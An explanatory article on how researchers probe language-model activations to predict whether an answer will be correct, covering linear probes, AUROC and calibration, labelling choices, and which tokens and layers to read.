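# How task and query affect the self-knowledge signal inside language models

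## What it means for a model's internals to show that it knows

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly, and uses the result to choose the next word. The intermediate numbers, called activations, can hold information that never reaches the finished text, including information about whether the answer will be right. The *self-knowledge signal* is whatever in the activations predicts that the model knows an answer or will give it correctly. To find it, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A *monitor* reads a model's activations or outputs while the model runs and flags doubtful cases, for instance to pass them to a person.

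One experiment shows the basic procedure. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, thousands of questions from TriviaQA, a large public trivia collection. They copied the model's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. They then marked each answer right or wrong and fitted a probe to predict the mark from the activations. On questions held back from the fitting, the probe scored a question the model got right above one it got wrong about 83% of the time. When the model was asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the corresponding figure was 58%.

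The same probe, applied unchanged to a set of school math word problems called GSM8K, ordered such pairs correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared 90 prompt configurations across five models and found that the wording could push a model's yes-or-no scores to one side of a fixed threshold while changing their order far less. A monitor tuned on trivia could therefore do no better than chance on word problems, and could flag everything or nothing after an edit to the prompt.

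In this work, "knows" means only that the model's answer matched the reference, which is the label the probe predicts. A lucky guess therefore counts as knowledge and a slip as ignorance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

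A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*: at any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. In symbols, leaving out some rescaling, layer l does this:

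h(l) = h(l−1) + attention's addition + feed-forward network's addition

The vector h has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The end of the question is a natural place to look. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the question's last token is the first that can draw on the whole question. Layers pass information through the residual stream, so a copy of that vector taken partway up the stack captures what the earlier layers have made available to the later ones. Most of the probes discussed below take such a copy as their input.

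### A linear probe worked by hand

The probe in the trivia experiment is about as simple as a classifier can be. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the activations from questions the model answered correctly, averaged those from questions it answered incorrectly, and subtracted:

w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

The line along w is the probe's *direction*. To score a new activation h, they took the midpoint μ of the two means and measured how far h lies from μ along that line:

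score = (h − μ)·w / |w|

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products, and |w| is the length of w.

In a two-coordinate example, if the activations for correct answers average (2, 1) and those for incorrect answers average (0, 1), then w = (2, 0), its length is 2, and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new activation h = (1.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2). The dot product with w is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, and dividing by the length of w gives a score of 0.5. The score is positive, so h falls on the side of the correct answers. The second coordinate of h is far from both averages but doesn't affect the score, because the two averages have the same second coordinate.

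The arithmetic is the same with real activations, but over thousands of coordinates, and it needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 labelled questions, and using 2,560 worked as well as using the full training set of 48,540.

Logistic regression is the other common linear probe. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, gives its form as σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs fit the right-or-wrong labels as closely as possible, instead of setting w to a difference of averages. The fit takes into account how the coordinates vary together.

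That can change how an answer is classified. Suppose that in the example above both groups form bell-shaped clouds around their averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.5 between the coordinates. A high second coordinate then tends to come with a high first coordinate whether or not the answer is correct, so logistic regression gives the second coordinate a negative weight to compensate. With plenty of data and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would give the answer at (1.5, 3) a probability of about 0.21 of being correct, although the difference of means classified it as correct.

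Logistic regression's extra flexibility lets it fit accidents of the training set when it has thousands of weights to set and few examples, which is why Villuri and colleagues penalise large weights. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on 50 samples. But a regression can learn little from 50 samples about how thousands of coordinates move together, so the gap could widen with more data.

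### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

The 83% figure for trivia is an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring would give 50%, and perfect separation of the two groups would give 100%.

Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than only the 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

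When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the trivia direction to questions about birth years, it scored some wrong answers above right ones. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and one of its lowest-scoring right answers was 1948 for the actor Jim Carter.

An AUROC also needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts, from the last token of a programming task, whether the model's code will pass its tests. The result suggests that the signal before an answer also exists outside trivia. But prompt length alone reached 0.657 on the same tasks, which is a fairer baseline for the probe than the chance level of 0.5.

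AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.3 to all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.67. But the change does affect a monitor that flags every answer scoring below 0.5. Before the change, the monitor catches one of the two wrong answers and mistakenly flags one correct answer. Afterwards, every score is above 0.5, so it flags nothing. A shift that moves the scores relative to the threshold without changing their ranking is an *offset*.

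*Calibration* is another separate property, and it applies to scores meant as probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. A calibrated predictor may still fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model gets 70 questions in 100 right, a predictor that outputs 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. The difference-of-means score is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to it until someone converts it into one. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on self-assessment in language models, and call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity. They also cite studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models can judge their own competence. Anyone comparing such studies should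 first check which property each one measured.

### Two early measures, P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this vocabulary comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on two measures of self-knowledge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being right. The model first answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, offer "True" and "False" as lettered options, and take the probability it gives to the letter for "True". This requires no training because the number comes from the model's ordinary output. When the prompt contained no solved examples from the task, P(True) tended to be near one half and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This was evidence, as early as 2022,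 that a prompt could shift the scores more than it changed their order.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, estimated from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 of the model's answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which trained the model to predict a probability of about two thirds. They added a small extra output to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the whole model.

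That last step distinguishes P(IK) from the probe in the trivia experiment, which leaves the model unchanged. Training the whole model can alter its activations, so an accurate P(IK) is evidence that a model can learn to predict its own success, but weaker evidence that the signal was already there before training.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether P(IK) carried over to new tasks. The table gives the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither version trained on GSM8K.

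| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The transfer was partial. The oddest result was on arithmetic, where a model trained only on trivia ranked questions better than it did on trivia itself, but still gave poor probabilities. Its Brier score on arithmetic (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.194, against 0.042 once arithmetic was part of the training. Ranking therefore transferred to arithmetic without calibration, a difference that a single summary of "generalisation" would have hidden. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities almost everywhere.

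Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of equal size but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, but by only about six percentage points, so general difficulty may account for much of what P(IK) measures.

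### The query and the readout

P(True) and P(IK) differ in both query and readout. The *query* is everything the monitored model receives: the question, its wording, the answer format and any instructions. The *readout* is the choice of token, layer and classifier or other interpreter used to extract the signal. P(True) gives the model a new prompt containing a proposed answer and takes the result from the model's ordinary output. P(IK) leaves the question as it is and takes the result from a trained addition at the last token.

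Changing the query can change the result substantially even when the readout stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, P(IK) rose to 78%. This increase is appropriate because the model could now find the answer in its input. Rephrasing a question without adding information should not change the result, but it sometimes does.

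In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish four places to read out uncertainty: the separate additions that the parts of each layer make, the residual stream, the probabilities of the next token, and the meanings of whole answers. Each is derived from the one before it, so information can be lost at each step but not added. In principle, then, a residual-stream vector contains at least as much information about the coming answer as the token probabilities computed from it. However, a linear probe misses any information that no single direction captures, and it needs labelled examples to find that direction.

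Changing the probe also takes much less computation than changing the wording of the query. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used roughly 160 GPU hours, most of it to run the models and collect activations, while fitting a probe took under three minutes on a CPU. Once the activations are saved, a researcher can try another layer or classifier with little extra computation. A new wording changes the activations, so the researcher has to run the model again to find out whether the old direction and threshold still fit.

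## Deciding what the monitor should detect

A probe learns whatever difference its labels mark, so anyone building a monitor first has to decide what the labels should represent. "The model knows the answer" can mean at least five different things.

| Target | Example | The label is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| The model will answer correctly | "What is the capital of Australia?" | the model answers "Canberra" |
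| The model is recalling a stored fact | "The name of the father of Barack Obama is" | the answer depends on what the model has learned about Obama |
| A given statement is true | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | the statement is true, whoever wrote it |
| The question can be answered | "Ana had some apples and ate three. How many are left?" | the question gives enough information (here it doesn't, so the label is 0) |
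| The model is confident | "What is 14 × 14?" | the model endorses its own answer |

The truth of a statement and the answerability of a question don't depend on the model, so researchers can reuse labels for them across models. For correctness, recall and confidence, they have to collect labels from the model they plan to monitor.

### Being right, being confident and recognising the truth

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which correctness and confidence differ. A model calculates 14 × 14 and answers 197. When asked whether that answer is correct, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. The right answer is 196, so the example gets a 0 for correctness and a 1 for confidence.

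A model endorses most of its correct answers, so a probe trained on correctness labels may detect endorsement instead. Lu tested this with maths problems and questions about film casts. He sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and asked the model to judge one of each. He then fitted a difference-of-means direction using only the right-or-wrong labels and applied it to cases where the model had misjudged its answers. Across four models, with the direction fitted on one subject and tested on the other, it scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs. Training on correctness labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe detects correctness, though Lu kept only firm judgements, so we can't tell from this result how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

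Confidence also needs a more exact definition before it is used as a label. A builder could define it as the percentage a model states, the probability of its answer tokens, or its willingness to stand by the answer. According to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly at right angles, so moving an activation along one barely changes its score on the other.

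A model can also fail to give an answer that a probe could recognise as correct from the model's activations. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a statement follows from given premises. It reached an AUROC of 0.964 on trials where the model's own answers were right only 50% of the time. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work on factual knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, in which models ranked the correct answer highest internally but systematically failed to output it. In such cases, a truth probe would give the correct statement a high score, so using that score to predict the model's answer would give the wrong prediction.

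Truth probes also have a practical weakness. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that researchers often train the probes on artificial statements, which limits how well they judge text the model wrote itself.

Answerability differs from all of these because a perfect model would still have to decline some questions. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores accuracy on answerable questions separately from the rate of "unknown" replies to unanswerable ones, then averages the two. A model that replied "unknown" to everything would score 0 on the first, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall, so the average alone would not show that it never answers a question.

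### Recall can be strong when the answer is wrong

The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. That association can help a model complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly. It can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. This wrong answer still draws on something the model has stored about Obama, so its recall label would be 1 and its correctness label would be 0.

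Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether activations distinguish errors of this kind from correct answers. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each completed all the prompts.

To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of its next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as an *associated hallucination*, one that depended on learned associations with the name. They classed the rest as *unassociated hallucinations*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

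The activations behind associated errors looked much like those behind correct answers. At the person's name, the vectors had about the same length in both groups, while those for unassociated errors were around 5% shorter in the middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, the vectors within each group started out with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means two vectors point the same way). By layer 25, this had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because information about each person had made the vectors diverge. For unassociated errors, it had fallen only to about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues also computed a silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated groups. It was 0.397 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors.

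They then trained a separate detector for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUROC for Llama. The sampling method's AUROC comes from a smaller test, with 200 cases per category and five answers to each prompt.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
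| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral showed the same gap, with last-token AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63. Sampling the model several times didn't solve the problem, presumably because a strong false association produces the same wrong answer each time.

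Part of the resemblance comes from how Cheang and colleagues chose the groups. They selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the name, so a strong flow of attention from the name is expected in those errors, as they acknowledge. Corrupting the activations at the name and at the last token provides independent evidence, because it also had large effects on both correct answers and associated errors. The cut between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so an "unassociated" error can depend on the name as much as those answers do. The experiments cover only short factual completions by two fairly small models.

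An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, claimed that models encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The later version claims that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The weaker claim fits the results better because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, though poor for a monitor.

A monitor can have a good overall score and still detect associated errors poorly. If a single probe had Llama's last-token AUROCs of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the others, it would score about 0.89 on all the errors together, because only 16% of them were associated.

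The share of associated errors rises for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues split the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the most viewed group, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly 30% of the mistakes were the kind that probes tend to miss. Training on both kinds of error together lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

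Training the model itself had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, and it then refused 82% of new prompts of that kind. It also refused 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it had answered correctly, so it treated these two groups almost alike. When they fine-tuned it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

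Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, labeled recall without intervening on attention, by checking where the tokens of the correct answer ranked in the model's output. They called a fact known if more of those tokens fell in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and forgotten if the reverse was true. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.90. However, a model may never output a token that it ranks 400th, so it can still get a "known" fact wrong. Each fact also needs its own label, because the model recalled some facts and missed others for 1,865 of the 3,669 people, films, cities and songs in the dataset.

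### Turning answers into labels

A builder who has settled on correctness still has to choose how to measure it. The method that needs the least compute takes one answer per question, usually by greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Cheang and colleagues used this method. But one answer can't distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it gets right slightly more often than not. Repeated sampling can, but the builder then has to decide how to turn a success rate into a label.

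Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 samples. The question counts as known with a cutoff of 0.5 but unknown with a cutoff of 0.7, so the probe receives opposite labels for the same behaviour.

Several published methods discard questions on which a model's answers are mixed. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to abstain, and counts a question as known if at least 7 of 10 answers are right and unknown if at least 7 are wrong. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) is stricter and requires all the answers to be right or all to be wrong. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) instead keeps a middle category for partial knowledge, and requires 90% accuracy for "know". Discarding the middle gives cleaner labels, and Yang and colleagues found that their method worked about as well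 with other cutoffs. But a monitor in use will also encounter the middle questions, so a test without them will probably overstate how well the probe works.

Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, a fresh set of ten would contain at least seven right answers 38% of the time and at least seven wrong ones 5% of the time. The rule used by Yang and colleagues would therefore label the same question known in some runs, discard it in most, and occasionally label it unknown. One way to avoid this is to train the probe to predict the success rate itself and choose the cutoff afterwards. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* did this, and the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the measured rates.

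A success rate describes a question, however, and a monitor may need to assess one particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares question-level and answer-level signals early in a model's reasoning. Across different questions, activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A builder who wants to catch the wrong answers among the 10 samples should label each answer separately.

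Some researchers label questions by how consistent the model's answers are, without using reference answers. *KA2L* (2026) groups 10 sampled answers by meaning and counts a question as known if they mostly agree. This method labels a repeated mistake as knowledge. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both consistency and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about events after the training data of the OLMo 2 models ended. The 7-billion-parameter model's most common choice made up 73% of its samples on average, but its accuracy was 33%. Ye and colleagues had removed questions that the models could answer without the options, which lowers the accuracy, but the gap still shows that a model's answers can agree much more often than they are correct.

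The marking method also affects the labels. Exact matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it would reject "Honolulu, Hawaii" if the reference says "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues first extracted the name or date from the answer and compared it with the reference. If that failed, they asked another language model to judge. They told the judge to ignore hedges such as "it is possible that", so a hesitant correct answer counted the same as a firm one, which is suitable for labelling correctness but unsuitable for labelling confidence. The choice of questions can also make labels misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that if most of the wrong answers concern events after the training cutoff, the probe may only learn to recognise recent dates.

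How to treat "I don't know" is a separate decision. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased trivia and factual questions and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They divided the questions that a model had first failed into three groups: those it answered correctly under some variation, those it never answered correctly but sometimes expressed uncertainty about, and those it always got wrong without expressing uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the shares were 62%, 2% and 36%. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" moved most of the third group into another group, changing the shares to 64%, 32% and 4%.

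Counting "I don't know" as wrong can make a detector look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", the same detectors missed half of the remaining confident errors. A monitor would be most useful for catching those errors, since a reader can already see an "I don't know".

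The questions that recovered under some variation also need careful labeling, because the median share of correct answers across 30 paraphrases was only 17% for one model and 13% for the other. Kim and colleagues count the knowledge as accessible because at least one variation elicited it, but a threshold of 50% correct would label most of these questions unknown. The labels in their study stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

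### Choosing the target from the action

These choices become easier once the builder knows what action a flag will trigger. A workable rule is to label a case positive if that action would have improved the outcome.

If the monitor makes the model **abstain**, it should predict whether the model will answer correctly, and the threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever its success rate is above 0.5, so it should attempt a question it gets right in 6 of 10 samples. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the model should abstain on that question.

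If the monitor triggers a **look-up**, a label based only on missing recall would fail to catch "Chicago". A better label comes from running the model with and without the retrieved document and marking the questions where the document turned a wrong answer into a right one. This takes more compute, but it accounts for the fact that a document doesn't always help. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that persisted under every rephrasing. The look-up may also be unnecessary for errors that a rephrasing can fix.

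If the monitor makes the model **ask** the user something, it should detect answerability, but only for questions where the user could supply the missing information. For example, Ana may know how many apples she had, but no user can settle a question about next year's election. The model should also ask when a request is ambiguous. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) explores directions in activations that represent ambiguity. Its experiments concern calibration, so a builder would still have to test whether those directions identify the requests worth asking the user about.

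If the monitor escalates answers to a person, it should detect whether each answer is wrong. The labels should give "I don't know" its own category, and the test should report confident errors separately, with associated errors as their own group. The monitor shouldn't target low confidence instead, because it would then let through confident errors, such as 197 as the answer to 14 × 14.

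## Choosing the token and the layer to read

After settling the labels, the builder chooses which activations to give the probe. A 32-layer model that reads a 20-token question and writes a 20-token reply produces more than a thousand vectors. The token determines which text a vector can contain information about, and the layer determines how much processing that text has gone through.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city."

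| Where the probe reads | What the model has processed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question ("?") | The whole question | Any answer |
| First token of the reply ("The") | The question and one word | The answer, unless the reply starts with it |
| Last token of the exact answer ("Canberra") | The question and the complete answer | Anything the model adds later, including a correction |
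| Token just after the answer (here the comma) | The question, the complete answer and one more token | Later text |
| Average over the reply | The whole reply | The order of the tokens, and most of the answer's weight |

The last token of the question is the only one of these positions that lets a monitor act before the model writes anything. But the vector there is the same for every reply to that question, so if a model answers correctly in 6 of 10 samples, a probe at that position must give the six right answers and the four wrong ones the same score. In a chat model, formatting tokens usually separate the question from the reply, so the question ends before the prompt does.

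Averaging across tokens removes the need to locate the answer, but it dilutes the signal. If the answer is one of ten tokens, a shift that appears only at that token moves the average by a tenth as much.

### Finding the exact answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much the choice of token matters when models reply freely. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they found these tokens with simple text rules. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer and checked that the copied text appeared in the reply. They dropped the question after five failed attempts.

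They then trained a logistic regression at each position and used validation data to choose the layer. The table gives the AUROC for two models on trivia, mathematics problems, and WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to.

| Token | Mistral 7B Instruct: trivia / WinoBias / maths | Llama 3 8B Instruct: trivia / WinoBias / maths |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.72 |
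| Last token of the reply | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.95 |

Reading the exact answer gave the best result every time. The gain over the last token of the reply was at least 0.13 on mathematics but only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. When an answer had several tokens, the last one worked better than the first, which makes sense if the later tokens determine whether a name or number is right. The token just after the answer worked about as well.

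Across most of the ten datasets and four models, the signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the reply went on, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again towards the end of the reply, though not as high. The probes did not generalize to tasks that required different skills, even with a well-chosen token.

Restricting the model's own output scores to the exact answer helped less consistently. For Mistral, averaging the logits over the exact answer instead of the whole reply raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.68 on trivia but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.54 on WinoBias.

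A deployed monitor has no reference answer to search for, so it would have to extract every answer with a model or with text rules. This seems feasible for short factual answers. When Orgad and colleagues had four models extract the answers from 1,000 of their own trivia replies, the success rates were between 95% and 99%. Extracting every answer the same way would also remove a possible source of bias. In the original procedure, a text search located many of the correct answers and a model located the wrong ones, so any systematic difference in where the two methods ended an answer could have helped the probe.

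### A confidence signal after the answer

The token after the answer can also help show when a model starts to assess its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested when a model computes the confidence it later states. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a newline, and then an instruction to rate its confidence. The newline comes before the instruction, so its vector can't reflect the request for a rating. If changing that vector changes the rating, the model must have begun to assess the answer before the request.

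Subtracting the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers gives a difference vector. Adding this vector to the newline's activation raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention on the next token had no effect.

Disturbing the content of the answer could also change the rating. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's vector with one from a different question. A vector from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating, and a vector from a high-confidence answer raised it, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between answers of equal confidence caused only a general disturbance, not these shifts.

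They also traced the route the information takes by blocking attention between particular tokens. The model produces its rating at the last token of the prompt. Blocking that token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, peaking earlier, in layers 22 to 28. This order suggests the model assesses the answer at the newline and retrieves the result later. With a longer prompt, though, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, possibly because the information also passed through the many tokens in between.

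This signal differs from the model's token probabilities. A probe on activations at the newline explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens. That comparison somewhat favours the probe, which can use thousands of coordinates. The interventions are better evidence. The token just before the answer produces the probabilities for the first answer token, but changing its activations did not affect stated confidence.

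A different signal doesn't necessarily detect mistakes better. The average log-probability of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

The newline also matters when a model checks its own work. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the newline was much better still (at least 0.89). The probe was far weaker at predicting whether a second attempt would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, its AUROC was 0.61, compared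 with 0.48 for stated confidence and output probabilities combined.

To test whether the newline contributes to these judgements, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which nearly abolished the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original newline vector at layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing the newline's information while leaving the answer intact did no measurable harm, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. Restoring the token after the newline brought back none of the ability, even though a probe could predict the model's judgement from that token. A monitor can still use such a token because it only needs to predict the judgement, but changing the model's behaviour requires a position that affects it.

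All of this concerns the model's judgement of its answer, and that judgement can be wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran probed Gemma 4 31B on 2,000 four-option factual questions. At the position after the answer, a probe predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the last token of the question, these figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The 0.53 for correctness is far below the 0.83 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found at the end of open trivia questions. Lucky guesses among four options may explain part of the difference.

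The best token to read depends on what the probe is meant to predict. For abstention, the token after the answer is a strong candidate. For correctness, the builder should compare that token with the exact answer tokens on the task at hand, and check whether the probe still works when the model endorses a wrong answer.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

At the lowest layers, the vector for a question mark is much the same whatever the question, because attention has added little to it yet. Similarly, in Gemma 3, the vector for the newline after the answer took in information from the answer mainly in layers 22 to 28, so a probe at layer 5 would be too early. Probes often do worse at the final layers than at the middle ones, probably because the model is by then computing its next token, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right.

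*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared layers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of true and false responses. A logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. The best layer was between layers 12 and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but was layer 18 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

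In other work, the best layer comes after the middle. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) read the second-to-last token of the reply in three sizes of Qwen3. The median best layer across their datasets was 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the next and 57 of 64 in the largest. The middle layer is thus a reasonable default when there are too few labels for a search, but a search will usually find a better layer.

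Choosing the layer with the highest score and reporting that score from the same data tends to overstate how well the layer works. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.037. If the sampling errors were independent across layers, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 0.78 on average. The errors are correlated between neighbouring layers, so the real inflation would be smaller.

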